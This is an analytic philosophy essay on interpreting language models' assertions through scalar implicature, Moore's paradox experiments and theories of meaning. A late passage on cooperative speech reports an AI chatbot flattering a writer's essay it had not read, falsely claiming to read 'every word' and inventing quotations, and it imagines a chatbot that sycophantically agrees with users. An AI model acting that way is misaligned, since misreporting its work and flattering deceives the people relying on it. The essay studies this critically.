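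The party game also tests production. When Qwen3 32B gave the clues, human listeners missed the target by 15.5 points on average, or 14.2 if the model had reasoned step by step. They missed by 9.0 points with clues from people, though the comparison probably favours people because the researchers had selected the best human clue for each problem. Qwen3 improved when it generated 32 possible clues and weighed them by how well a simulated listener would guess the target from each. Human listeners then missed by 11.6 points, while Qwen3 itself missed by 6.8 with these clues and 9.9 with the human ones. The improved clues therefore suited Qwen3 better than they suited people. We would expect this if the model's usage differed somewhat from ours, but we would also expect it because the clues were chosen with a language model as the simulated listener.

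### A production experiment

Few published experiments seem to measure how often models say "some" when they have the information that "all" is true, or whether they stand by what they have implied. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues considered having models continue a conversation and checking whether the new text was consistent with what the speakers had implied, but decided against it because it would have required human judges. An experiment on "some" and "all" would need less human judging, since a program could do much of the counting.

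The experimenter could proceed as follows.

1. **Give the model the facts in text.** It sees the pass mark and the marks of eight students. In one version all eight passed, in another five did, and in a third five passed and the other three scripts are unmarked. In a separate conversation, the experimenter asks how many passed, to check that the model can read the list.
2. **Ask for a report.** The model tells a colleague how the class did, in one sentence and without figures. The experimenter repeats this in several hundred new conversations.
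3. **Change things that should not matter.** These include the students' names, the order of the list and the wording of the request. The experimenter also replaces the exam with parcels or software tests.
4. **Change things that should matter.** The colleague asks either whether all the students passed or whether any did, which, as *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) also notes, affects whether "some" suggests "not all". Other versions tell the model to be tactful or strictly literal.
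5. **Ask follow-up questions.** Whenever the model has said "some", the experimenter makes copies of the conversation and asks each one, in various ways, whether anyone failed. In half the copies she first deletes the marks. With the marks present, the answers show whether the model will endorse what its sentence suggested. Without them, it has only its own sentence to go on, so they show how it interprets its own "some".

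The follow-ups should use ordinary questions such as "Did anyone fail?" rather than ask the model to classify its own implicatures. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) found that language models were better at intuitive judgements than at judgements in theoretical terms, and that they were good at suggesting alternative expressions.

Let q be the share of reports in which the model says "some" when it knows that only some of the students passed, and r the share when it knows that all did. If the two situations are equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears "some" should give "not all passed" a probability of q / (q + r). The teacher in the earlier example always said "some" when not everyone had passed, so q was 1 and the probability depended only on r. A model might usually say "most" or "just over half" instead, which would make q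 lower. Suppose it says "some" in 20 per cent of its reports when five of the eight students passed and in 1 per cent when all did. The probability is then 0.20 / 0.21, or about 0.95. If a trivial rewording of the request raised r to 20 per cent, the probability would fall to 0.5, and the same sentence would be no evidence that anyone had failed. With 500 conversations for each wording, chance could not plausibly explain such a difference.

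The model would have a stable practice if q and r stayed roughly the same when the wording changed, and shifted in understandable ways when the question or purpose changed. An interpreter could work with a low r, which would make the practice similar to the usual human one, or with an r as high as q, which would mean that the model uses "some" literally, as the logic lecturer does. The follow-ups should also fit the reports. If the model says "some" when everyone passed and, with the marks in front of it, answers that nobody failed, that is consistent with literal use. But if it then reads its own "some" as "not all" once the marks are gone, it interprets the word differently from how it uses it.

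Large changes in q or r after trivial rewordings would count against a stable practice, as would follow-up answers that depended on how the experimenter phrased the question. An effect of instructions would be harder to assess. An interpreter who knows that the model was told to be tactful can allow for it, as she would with a tactful person. But developers often give models standing instructions that users do not see, and a practice that is regular under such instructions could still mislead those users. The experimenter would also have to repeat the test for each new version of a model, because different fine-tuning could change the rates.

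A good result for "some" would not automatically extend to other words. Pairs such as "warm" and "hot" also form scales, but people draw the inference from the weaker word much more readily for some pairs than for others. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests limited to "some" and "all" may overstate models' pragmatic abilities, and the same caution applies to tests of what models say. If an interpreter lacks such measurements for the model she is using and it writes "Some of the tests passed", she can credit it with believing that at least one passed, provided she takes it to be sincere. She should ask it whether any failed before ascribing the belief that some did.

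## Moore's paradox: whether a model's assertions express belief

In 1942 the British philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that nobody can sensibly say, "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." The usual example today is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." This could well be true, because it may be raining while the speaker sits indoors with no opinion about the weather. Someone else could say "It is raining, but she doesn't believe that it is" without sounding odd. The statement is absurd only when she makes it about herself, in the present tense. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox, and such sentences Moorean.

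Moore explained that a person who asserts something implies that she believes it. The speaker therefore implies with the first half of her sentence what she denies with the second. Davidson held similarly that a speaker who asserts something represents herself as believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion notes that this sense of "represent" is hard to define. A woman who says "There are black swans" presents herself as believing it, even though she is not talking about her own beliefs. An actor who says "I'm in the biology department" on stage does not present himself as believing it, because the audience understands that only his character claims to. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that a speaker who asserts something represents herself as knowing it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Knowledge Norms*). Since knowing something normally involves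 believing it, an interpreter can work with either version.

An interpreter relies on the link between assertion and belief whenever she ascribes a belief from what a speaker says. If a model's sentences were like an actor's lines, they would not present the model as believing anything. Assuming the model was sincere would not help, so the interpreter would have to find out what it believes in some other way.

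A hearer may reject a Moorean sentence without recognising the link between assertion and belief. Williams (2013), in *Moore's paradox and the priority of belief thesis*, notes that silently believing such a sentence is also absurd, and that the orthodox approach explains the absurd belief first. The hearer might therefore reject the sentence only because nobody sensible would believe it. To test whether he also considers what asserting involves, an experimenter has to keep the words the same and vary whether the speaker asserts them.

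### Belief or good reasons?

Philosophers also disagree about when a speaker may properly assert something. Two of the proposed norms of assertion matter most here:

- **The belief norm:** assert something only if you believe it.
- **The justification norm:** assert something only if you are justified in believing it, whether or not you do.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a case in which the justification norm and the belief norm conflict. Stella, a schoolteacher, firmly believes in creationism but recognises that the scientific evidence favours evolution. She tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her assertion satisfies the justification norm but violates the belief norm. The reverse is true of someone who asserts a hunch, since he believes what he says but has no good reason to.

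Experiments on ordinary people mostly favour the justification norm. *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer 2021), a study with 1,091 participants, found that a false claim can be appropriate to assert as long as the speaker has good reasons to believe it. Earlier experiments had suggested that people think speakers should assert only what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence that many participants in those experiments took "should she say it?" to ask what would serve the speaker's aims rather than what she was entitled to say. Settling the matter will probably take further research, according to the encyclopedia.

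If a speaker follows the justification norm, her assertion mainly shows what her evidence supports. An interpreter can usually infer that she also believes it, since people tend to believe what they have good reason to believe, but that inference would be wrong about Stella. *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* argues that researchers need not believe the conclusions they publish. A model that answers questions from documents it is given could be in a similar position to Stella's. Its answer would then be good evidence of what the documents support and weaker evidence of what it believes.

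### Twelve models and a side gate

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, carried out the first test of Moore's paradox on language models. They chose 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and put each into three sentences:

- Moorean: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- Coherent: "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- Contradictory: "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

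They told each model that someone called Robin had made the statement and asked whether what she said made sense. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. Each model answered both with reasoning turned off and with it on.

The models accepted the coherent sentences most often, then the Moorean ones, then the contradictions, except for Haiku with reasoning on. With reasoning on, the Qwen models and Haiku rejected the Moorean sentences, while the K2 and Gemma models still accepted about half of them. Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández (2026), in *Moore perspective-taking*, found the same order in six experiments with 600 people, and it made no difference whether the speaker was a person or an artificial agent such as ChatGPT. People therefore seem to find a Moorean sentence as odd from a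 chatbot as from a person. This is evidence about how people interpret a chatbot's assertions, which could still have no connection to any beliefs.

Zheng and colleagues then checked whether the models had simply memorised that sentences of this form are unacceptable. They reworded the second half, for example to "but I don't believe that is the case", and in other versions inserted extra text between the halves. No model family accepted the changed sentences more often than the originals, although a few individual models accepted some of them more often.

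The next test used the same sentence in a different speech act. In the new story, a teacher asks each pupil to read a sentence from a worksheet aloud and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says that the side gate is closed, and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The remark makes sense here because she is only reading the first half aloud. The researchers compared how often models accepted it in this story and in one where Robin made the whole remark as her own comment. They included two other sentences as controls, in case the classroom story made models more lenient in general.

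| What Robin says | Rise in acceptance, reasoning on | Rise in acceptance, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| The Moorean sentence, with its first half on the worksheet | 53 points | 40 points |
| The coherent sentence, with its first half on the worksheet | 6 points | 15 points |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", with neither half on the worksheet | −4 points | 10 points |

When the model answers without reasoning, general leniency could account for 10 or 15 of the 40 points, but the rest comes from the model responding to whether Robin was asserting or reading. This answers the worry that the model rejects the sentence only because nobody could sensibly believe it, since such a model would have no reason to change its answer when Robin read half of the sentence from a sheet.

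### Adding norms to the speaker

These answers could come from reasoning about what Robin would be willing to assert. To work out what such reasoning would predict, Zheng and colleagues extended the Rational Speech Act model, in which a listener infers a speaker's situation by considering what she would have said in each. They began with four situations, or speaker states:

| Robin's state | Is the gate closed? | Her evidence | Her belief | What she is doing | Can she sensibly say the Moorean sentence? |
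|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced | Yes | It is closed | It is closed | Asserting | No |
| No view | Yes | None | None | Asserting | No |
| Doubting | Yes | It is closed | It is not closed | Asserting | Yes |
| Reading | No | It is not closed | It is not closed | Reading "It is closed" aloud | Yes |

In the doubting state, Robin has looked at the gate and it was closed, but it is always open at this time of day and she can't shake the feeling that it is open now. In each state she chooses among four remarks: that the gate is closed, that it is not closed, that she doesn't know, and the Moorean sentence.

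The basic speaker considers only true remarks and prefers those that are true in fewer states, because they give a literal listener more information. When Robin has no view, three of the four remarks are true. "It is closed" is true in three of the states, so it gets a weight of 1/3, while "I don't know" and the Moorean sentence are each true in two, so they get 1/2. After scaling the weights to sum to 1, she says the Moorean sentence with probability 0.375, although this is the case that Moore found absurd. When she is reading, she never says it, because its first half is false.

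The researchers therefore changed the part of the speaker's utility that concerns truth. With all states equally likely, the new rule is

S₁(u | s) ∝ A(s, u) / N(u),

where N(u) is the number of states in which the remark u is literally true. A(s, u) is 1 if the norm for what Robin is doing allows her to say u in state s, and 0 if it does not. In the basic version, A is 1 for true remarks and 0 for false ones. The norm for reading aloud lets Robin say what is on the page whatever she believes, so in the reading state she says "It is closed" with probability 0.4 and the Moorean sentence with probability 0.6. When she has no view, the belief norm and the justification norm both forbid the Moorean sentence, because she has neither belief nor evidence that the gate is closed.

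The two norms give different results when Robin is doubting. The justification norm lets her say that the gate is closed, because she saw that it was, and add that she doesn't believe it. The belief norm forbids both remarks but lets her say, falsely, that the gate is not closed. Zheng and colleagues count the Moorean sentence as acceptable here, so on their account only the justification norm gives the right answer. A defender of the belief norm would dispute that entry in the table.

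### Speakers who say what they believe

For the main experiment, the researchers asked the twelve models why Robin might have made each remark, and grouped the many thousands of suggestions into twelve states. These included the original four, as well as states in which Robin has conflicting evidence, is teasing a worried friend, or is exhausted and says the wrong sentence.

They then questioned each model in two ways, using 50 of the propositions. To find the model's speaker, they described a state and asked how likely Robin was to make each remark, from 0 to 10. To find its listener, they gave it a remark and asked how likely each state was. They scaled both sets of ratings to add up to 1. Models often give a small rating to something they treat as impossible, so the researchers set a cut-off for each model using two clear states, in which Robin has seen whether the gate is closed and believes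 what she saw. They counted a remark as possible only if its rating was reliably above the cut-off.

Most of the speakers matched the belief norm better than the justification norm. When Robin was doubting, nearly all the models predicted that she would say the gate was not closed, against her own evidence. With reasoning on, Haiku gave this remark 61 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for "It is closed" and 7 per cent for the Moorean sentence. But the K2 models, with reasoning on, fitted both norms about equally well, and three of the four treated the Moorean sentence as something a doubting Robin might say.

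This apparent difference between the models and Kneer's participants may reflect the different questions they were asked. Kneer investigated what a speaker may appropriately assert, whereas the models had to predict what Robin would say. Someone who accepts the justification norm could still predict that a person who believes the gate is open will say so. The ratings are therefore more direct evidence of what the models expect speakers to say than of which norm the models accept.

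### Listeners who do not match them

If a model interpreted Robin's remarks by considering what she would be willing to say, its listener would attribute the Moorean sentence only to states in which its speaker might say it. Zheng and colleagues counted a false positive when the listener considered a state possible but the speaker would not say the sentence in it. They counted a false negative when the speaker would say the sentence in a state the listener ruled out, and they tested for these by describing the state and asking whether the remark made sense.

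Without reasoning, the false-positive rate ranged from 2 to 34 per cent across model families, and the false-negative rate from 0 to 25 per cent. Turning reasoning on raised the false-positive rate to between 27 and 58 per cent, while the false-negative rate changed by at most 11 points. Three models without reasoning, and one with it, matched their own speakers in every state. Most false positives occurred in states where the gate is closed but Robin believes it is not. Several models predicted that a doubting Robin would say "It is not closed" and never the Moorean sentence, but when given the Moorean sentence, they treated it as quite possible that she was doubting.

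Some of this mismatch may come from the cut-off. A remark can be unlikely in every state and still point to one of them once somebody has made it. The ratings of Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning illustrate this. Its speaker gave the Moorean sentence only 4 per cent when Robin was doubting, which fell below the cut-off and so counted as impossible. But the sentence was rare in the other states too. If all twelve states are equally likely and the small ratings are taken at face value, the listener's answers should be roughly as follows:

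| Robin's state | Speaker: chance of the Moorean sentence | Listener: what this implies | Listener: what the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubting | 4% | 15% | 17% |
| Teasing | 5% | 19% | 21% |
| Reading | 6% | 23% | 10% |
| Conflicting evidence, leaning towards "not closed" | 1% | 4% | 11% |

The model's listener fits its speaker well in the first two rows and poorly in the last two. The published rates may therefore overstate the mismatch between listeners and speakers, but this model would still have a real mismatch without the cut-off.

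### A rule about assertion

Zheng and colleagues analysed 1,741 reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before it answers, to see what the models did instead. Another language model divided each trace into steps and sorted them into thirteen types. When the Moorean sentence had no context, the models rejected it in 70 per cent of traces by citing a rule, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. When Robin was doubting or reading, the models mostly reached "yes" by reinterpreting the sentence, for example as expressing an inner conflict or reporting what her notes said. No model reasoned from her evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert in any of the traces.

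The researchers conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. This seems too strong for the traces that cite the link between assertion and belief, since "a sincere speaker believes what she asserts" is a claim about speakers. A model that applies it to Robin is using something close to the belief norm, though by recalling a principle rather than imagining what Robin might say. The conclusion fits better when a model only recognises a famous example. In some tests, the Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their traces.

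Haiku sometimes followed the rule instead of the context. When Robin was doubting, Haiku cited the rule in every trace, and in about half of them the rule led it to reject her remark. Zheng and colleagues count these rejections as mistakes, but they would be correct on the belief norm.

### Does it matter how a model reaches its verdict?

The speaker ratings give an interpreter some reason to infer belief from assertion. Most of the models predict that people will assert what they believe even when their evidence points the other way. If a model's own assertions followed the same pattern, "The backup is running" would be good evidence that it believes the backup is running. The mismatch weakens this support, because a model that predicts speakers will follow the belief norm but doesn't apply that prediction when interpreting them may only be completing a familiar kind of story when it rates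 what Robin will say. There would then be less reason to expect the model's own reports to follow the norm.

An interpretationist can object that only the verdicts matter. Suppose two students hear Moorean sentences read aloud and accept and reject the same ones. One decides by imagining herself in the speaker's place, the other by remembering a lecture on Moore. If they would also agree about every other case, an interpretationist who counts only behaviour has no grounds for crediting them with different beliefs about assertion.

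But they probably would not agree about every other case, so an interpretationist has a reason to care how they reached their answers. The student who remembers the lecture may do worse with speech acts that it did not cover, such as "I promise to come, but I have no intention of coming". Zheng and colleagues tested one form of the paradox, in English, and left out sentences such as "It is raining, but I believe that it isn't." If models that rely on a recalled rule failed on less familiar cases, the best theory of their behaviour would have to describe the rule and its limits. The mismatch between speaker and listener answers is also a fact about behaviour, so an interpretationist should take it into account whatever produced it.

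Zheng and colleagues treat the reasoning traces as more behaviour, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced its answer. A trace that cites the link between assertion and belief is some evidence that the model believes in such a link, as a person's explanation of her own verdict would be. Some interpretationists also count facts about a system's insides, to avoid ascribing beliefs to Peacocke's Martian body. They have a further reason to care how the model reached its verdict, but they would want evidence about the computation itself, which the traces cannot supply.

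The experiments all concern what Robin says, but an interpreter needs to know whether the model's own assertions follow its beliefs. As with the teacher and her exam, the model's actions would be better evidence than its answers to further questions. Suppose that a model managing a company's servers reads on a status page that the backup is running, but also has logs showing that the page has often been wrong. It reports, "The backup is running." If it then switches off the main server without checking, a belief that the backup is running explains this action well. If it tests the backup first, it may have reported what the page supported without believing it, as Stella might. To rule out caution as the explanation, the interpreter should repeat the experiment where a mistake would do almost no harm.

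## Whether human conventions can supply what a model's practice leaves open

An interpreter who reads a model's reports has to decide whether it believes them and what it implies by a word such as "some". With a person, she would answer such questions by learning the person's habits. If models have no settled habits of this kind, perhaps the questions have no answers. No philosopher seems to have published this argument as a whole, so what follows is a reconstruction:

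1. A speaker has the beliefs that the best overall theory of her behaviour ascribes to her.
2. To get from her sentences to her beliefs, the theory needs pragmatic assumptions, and different assumptions lead to different beliefs.
3. A stable practice shows which assumptions are right.
4. Language models do not have a stable practice.
5. Nothing else shows which assumptions are right for them.
6. So theories that ascribe incompatible beliefs to a model can be equally good, and there is then no fact about which of those beliefs it has.

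The conclusion holds only if the competing interpretations fit all possible evidence equally well, because otherwise further observation could favor one of them. It also requires that models lack a stable practice. The evidence for that is mixed, since models answer inconsistently about "must" and "might" but more consistently about "if".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a more general reason to accept the claim. If someone asks a New Yorker how to get from Jackson Heights to the university, she may choose among many sentences, but they will all give the same directions. A model's random choices can change the directions, and nothing in the context explains the difference. Human speech does differ from a model's output in this way, but this shows only that inconsistent answers are possible. A model could still have a very steady practice, such as naming the right train in 999 conversations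 out of 1,000.

A model can also have good reason to change its behaviour when the context changes. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested three models on building instructions that left out some details. One speaker, Pia, wanted the models to fill the gaps in the obvious way. Another, Lisa, spoke literally, and her feedback often indicated that the obvious guess was wrong. GPT made the obvious guess 98 per cent of the time with Pia and 79 per cent with Lisa, Gemini 88.8 and 70 per cent, and Claude 92.4 per cent with both. Lisa's feedback gave GPT and Gemini a good reason to behave differently with her. The models were tested only as listeners, so the results don't show how they speak.

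### Two theories of one speaker

Suppose a speaker has reported the exam results of 1,000 classes. In 600 reports she said that "some" of the students passed, and in 400 she said that "all" of them did. An interpreter who has the reports but has never seen the marks wants to know how often she believed that not all of the students had passed.

In the Rational Speech Act model with two equally likely outcomes, a speaker who believes that all passed still says "some" at the rate r = 1 / (1 + 2^α), where α is the strength of her preference for the more informative word. The rate is 1/3 if α is 1, and 1/17 if α is 4.

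Let p be the share of classes in which she believes that not all passed. She says "all" only if she believes that all passed and does not settle for the weaker word, so

(1 − p) × (1 − r) = 0.4.

If α is 1, then 1 − p = 0.4 / (2/3) = 0.6, and p is 0.4. If α is 4, then 1 − p = 0.4 / (16/17) = 0.425, and p is 0.575. The two theories divide the reports as follows:

| What she believes and says | Reports if α is 1 | Reports if α is 4 |
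|---|---|---|
| Believes that not all passed, says "some" | 400 | 575 |
| Believes that all passed, says "some" | 200 | 25 |
| Believes that all passed, says "all" | 400 | 400 |

Both theories fit the record perfectly, but they ascribe different beliefs to her in 175 cases. When she says "some", the chance that she believes someone failed is 400/600, or about 0.67, on one theory and 575/600, or about 0.96, on the other. Other values of α fit just as well. A speaker who doesn't care which true word she uses would say "some" half the time when all passed, and p would then be 0.2. As α grows, p approaches 0.6.

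The interpreter can break the tie by giving the speaker evidence that they can both see. Suppose the interpreter gives the speaker 51 lists of marks in which every student passed. The speaker should say "some" for about 17 of them if α is 1, and for about 3 if α is 4. If the speaker reads the lists correctly, the interpreter knows she believes that every student passed, and can count how often she still says "some". If the count is 3, the interpreter concludes from the 1,000 reports that the speaker believed "not all" in about 575 cases.

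That inference assumes that the speaker used "some" the same way in the reports and the test. Suppose the speaker is a model that was told to be gentle when it wrote the reports for parents, but was writing database entries in the test. If it settled for "some" a third of the time when writing to parents, the right figure is 400, and an interpreter who relied on the test has misjudged 175 classes.

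She can fix this by running the test under the original instructions, which is easier with a model than with a teacher. But suppose the rate also jumps when she reorders the students' names. She would then need a separate rate for every prompt, and a theory that only listed these rates would not cover the next prompt. The separate rates would also be suspect, because she has to change the marks in the prompt to measure each one. If the model's usage is that sensitive to the prompt, changing the marks may alter its way of speaking as well as its beliefs.

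### What the conventions of English settle

A natural response is that the model writes English, so we should interpret it by the habits of English speakers, who rarely say "some" when they know that "all" is true and relevant. This response could draw support from Stone and Stojnić (2026), who argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a chatbot's words have their ordinary meanings even if the chatbot has no mind.

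Stone and Stojnić draw their evidence largely from people. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, has said something false about rats. The word kept its meaning even though she didn't intend to use it. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a word's meaning depends on the process that selected it and the history that connects it to earlier uses. Training gives a model something similar. "Racket" meaning noise appears near different words from "racket" meaning sports equipment, so a model that learns to predict text learns to treat the two differently. Stone and Stojnić compare the model to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves although it doesn't intend to follow the rules.

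Stone and Stojnić extend the account to words whose reference depends on context. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", the word "him" refers to Stanley if the sentence compares two similar acts, and to Phil if it describes Liz's response. Stone and Stojnić think that rules of the language decide the reference, whereas many philosophers would say that the speaker's intention does. They cite a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake about Reagan's sex, even though they could easily guess that the speaker meant Thatcher.

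Even if all of this is right, it does not settle which of the two theories of the exam reporter is correct, because "some" means the same thing in both. Stone and Stojnić also think that conventional rules govern presuppositions and the standards for vague words, but a similar rule that adds "not all" to "some" would not settle the question either. Speakers can cancel that addition, so the rule could apply only some of the time, and the interpreter would still have to find out whether the model had applied it.

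Stone and Stojnić's own examples also show that a sentence can mean something no one believes. A doctor looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The watch has stopped, and the patient he has in mind has moved to another room. A nurse who treats the wrong patient at the wrong time has done what the doctor said, although the doctor did not believe that patient should be treated then. In another example, the same chatbot conversation could come from human workers typing very fast, from a simple program that stitches together passages of text, or from a neural network. The sentences mean the same in each case, but the workers might believe what they typed, while few people would credit the stitching program with beliefs. Stone and Stojnić explicitly leave aside whether a chatbot itself means what its sentences mean.

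Human conventions might help indirectly. Lewis thought that facts about a speaker's population help to constrain a theory of the speaker. If two theories fit a model equally well, the one on which it follows ordinary English usage is simpler in one respect, because the interpreter can make the same assumptions about the model and the people whose writing it learned from. For an interpretationist, whatever makes a theory better also makes its ascriptions more likely to be true. So the model's own practice is not the only thing that could settle the matter.

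This tie-breaker works only if the model's usage is close to the human norm. If the model in tests said "some" anywhere from 2 to 60 per cent of the time when it knew that all had passed, depending on trivial changes of wording, the theory that it follows ordinary usage would make false predictions. The theory would then no longer be tied with the best alternatives, and its simplicity would not make up for its errors. Similarly, the rules of chess are enough to establish that a program has moved its bishop to a square where a pawn can take it, but we have to look at how the program plays to find out whether the move was a sacrifice or a blunder.

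An interpreter who relies on human conventions must also decide whose to use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and they hold that the speaker's intention determines which meaning applies. Hedges vary too. "Quite good" often means "fairly good" in Britain and "very good" in the United States, and a model has learned from writers in both countries. If it reports that the evidence is "quite good", the interpreter can look at its spelling and at how it uses "quite" elsewhere, but these are again facts about the model's own practice.

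### If the words have no meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject the starting point of the previous reply, since they think a model's sentences have no literal meaning for conventions to supply. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that she has said something false, because she meant the animal. They argue that a model has no intention that could settle which meaning "bat" has, since it represents the word by the same string of numbers in both cases.

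Stone and Stojnić's account of training offers an answer to that last point. A model starts with one set of numbers for "bat" but then recalculates them in light of the surrounding words, and they cite studies which found that the recalculated numbers distinguish quite fine differences of sense. An interpretationist would decide whether such differences amount to intentions by asking whether ascribing intentions best explains what the model does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye look instead for a certain kind of internal process, so an interpretationist cannot simply use their conclusion to support the underdetermination argument.

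They still have to explain why people learn so much from chatbots. They answer that readers give the text an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent and cooperative speaker produced it. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the answer mentions bats, she takes the word to mean the animals, because she will learn more that way. The same pretence would supply implicatures. A cooperative speaker who says that some of the tests passed thinks that others failed, so the reader looks for the failures and may well find them.

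She will have learned something about the software, but the pretence was not meant to reveal what the model believes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend choosing whichever interpretation is likely to give the reader the most knowledge, and this can depend on the reader. An engineer about to release the program has good reason to look for failures, while a colleague who only wants to know whether the tests can run has no use for the addition. If both are only pretending, neither is mistaken about the model.

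### What the designers intended

Perhaps the people who build a model can supply the intentions it lacks. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a "Message for SAMUEL", the name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The purpose the bank shares with its customers is enough to determine which one. On this view, a language model's sentences can be true or false, as a thermostat's display can, because the model's designers meant it to give true and relevant answers.

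Designers can sometimes fix implicatures too. A school program might print "All students passed" if the number of passes equals the class size, and "Some students passed" if it is lower but above zero. The programmer has set r to zero, so a parent who reads "some" can conclude that somebody failed. But as Stone and Stojnić point out, nobody writes such rules for a chatbot. Engineers choose how to train it, and the training adjusts an enormous number of values that together produce its wording. A general aim of being true and relevant doesn't determine when to say "some", because "some students passed" is true even when all of them did. The developers may also want the model to be tactful, which favours the weaker word in some conversations.

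A designer's intention determines what a device is supposed to do. A broken thermostat that always shows 70.3 degrees is still supposed to show the temperature, so its owner can complain that the display is false. But she would be unwise to infer anything about the room from it. If a model outputs "some passed" when it has the information that everyone passed, its user can likewise fairly complain that the report was misleading, whatever the model believed.

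In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton points to the intentions of users and of the companies that deploy models. If a manager asks a model to write to a client that some of the invoices are unpaid, the manager's purpose may well settle whether the email implies that the others have been paid. In that case, the client can infer the manager's belief from the email, not the model's. Leighton also argues that models take part in language by responding to its norms, for example by correcting themselves when challenged, but don't own those norms in the way that a person who can be held to her word does. Leighton denies that models have beliefs. An interpretationist can disagree and still use the corrections as evidence, provided the model corrects itself the same way when someone words the challenge differently.

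### Is a model a cooperative speaker?

Grice's inference from "some" to "not all" assumes the speaker is cooperating. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that language models do not cooperate in Grice's sense. A cooperative speaker must have what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation and to speak accordingly.

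In a joint project, someone who receives discursive respect ought to return it. If you are doing your share to help me find something out, I ought to do mine, and I would owe you an apology if I walked away while you were in mid-sentence. But someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes it nothing, so Almotahari concludes that the chatbot has no discursive respect for its user. Almotahari also notes that we don't expect the speech of very young children to carry the normal implicatures, and takes this as a sign that Grice's principle is not in force. If the same is true of models, an interpreter has no Gricean reason to take a model's "some" to imply "not all".

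One can accept that users owe chatbots nothing and still doubt the conclusion. Almotahari suggests that we owe models no respect because nobody can hurt them by slighting them. But a system that can't be hurt in this way might still reliably weigh a user's goal and choose its words to suit. Almotahari replies that such a state would not play the role of discursive respect, since part of that role is to create an obligation in return. An interpreter need not dispute this, because her calculation depends only on r, the rate at which the speaker uses "some" when "all" would be true, and the listener's obligations don't affect that rate.

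Almotahari allows that a reliable speaker could pass on knowledge without respect, and compares this to the calls of macaques. A hearer who relies on such signals may learn about the tests rather than about the speaker's mind. To ascribe a belief, the interpreter has to claim that the best explanation of the model's reliability is that it believes some of the tests failed and chooses its words in light of that belief. Almotahari does not rule this out, and says that the argument is compatible with models having many attitudes, including knowledge about the world. The argument does threaten the usual way of inferring those attitudes from what models say.

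Another reply appeals to training. Almotahari observes that a speaker who follows Grice's principle by accident would follow it only precariously, and that accident could not explain a stable pattern of speech. But developers reward models for answers that people find helpful, so a model that tells its user what they need to know is not doing so by accident. Children also learn some of their manners through praise and correction, and an adult's politeness can be dependable even if it began this way.

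How much this reply achieves depends on what the training has rewarded. Stone and Stojnić object that the rewards reflect the preferences of the people who rated the answers, not those of the current user. A model might even come to favour certain words whatever they mean. Stone and Stojnić imagine a chatbot that has learned to agree. A user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that he thinks it is P. If the answer is Q, the chatbot replies, "Yes, it's Q," even though this contradicts the user.

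They also discuss a real conversation from 2025, in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one of them "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it said it was reading "every word", and then quoted lines she had not written. An interpreter who assumed that ChatGPT was being informative would have badly misinterpreted its answers, and one who assumed that it was trying to please would have done better. Training can therefore produce a stable practice other than the cooperative one. To tell the two practices apart in the exam case, the interpreter could check whether the model's use of "some" changes with the result its user is hoping for.

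Almotahari also asks whether models even know what it is for an English sentence to be true, borrowing an idea from the philosopher Michael Dummett. Understanding what it is to win at chess requires knowing that players aim to win, as well as being able to sort final positions into wins and losses. Similarly, understanding truth requires knowing that speakers aim at it when they assert things. Almotahari argues that a speaker without discursive respect does not know how to guide her assertions by this aim, and presents this as a challenge to defenders of models.

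An interpretationist might answer with the chess program again. It has nothing at stake in the game, but it consistently rejects losing moves, and behaviour like this would lead her to say that it can tell winning from losing. A model that withdrew false statements, even ones its user liked, when it received new evidence would give her a similar reason to say that it can guide what it says by the truth.

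### How far the argument reaches

Under both theories of the exam reporter, when she says "all", she believes that everyone passed, because she never says something she believes to be false, whatever the value of α. When she says "some", she believes under both theories that at least one student passed. The theories differ only on whether she also believes that others failed. An interpretationist can therefore say that a speaker has every belief on which the tied theories agree, and that there is no fact about whether the speaker has the beliefs on which they differ.

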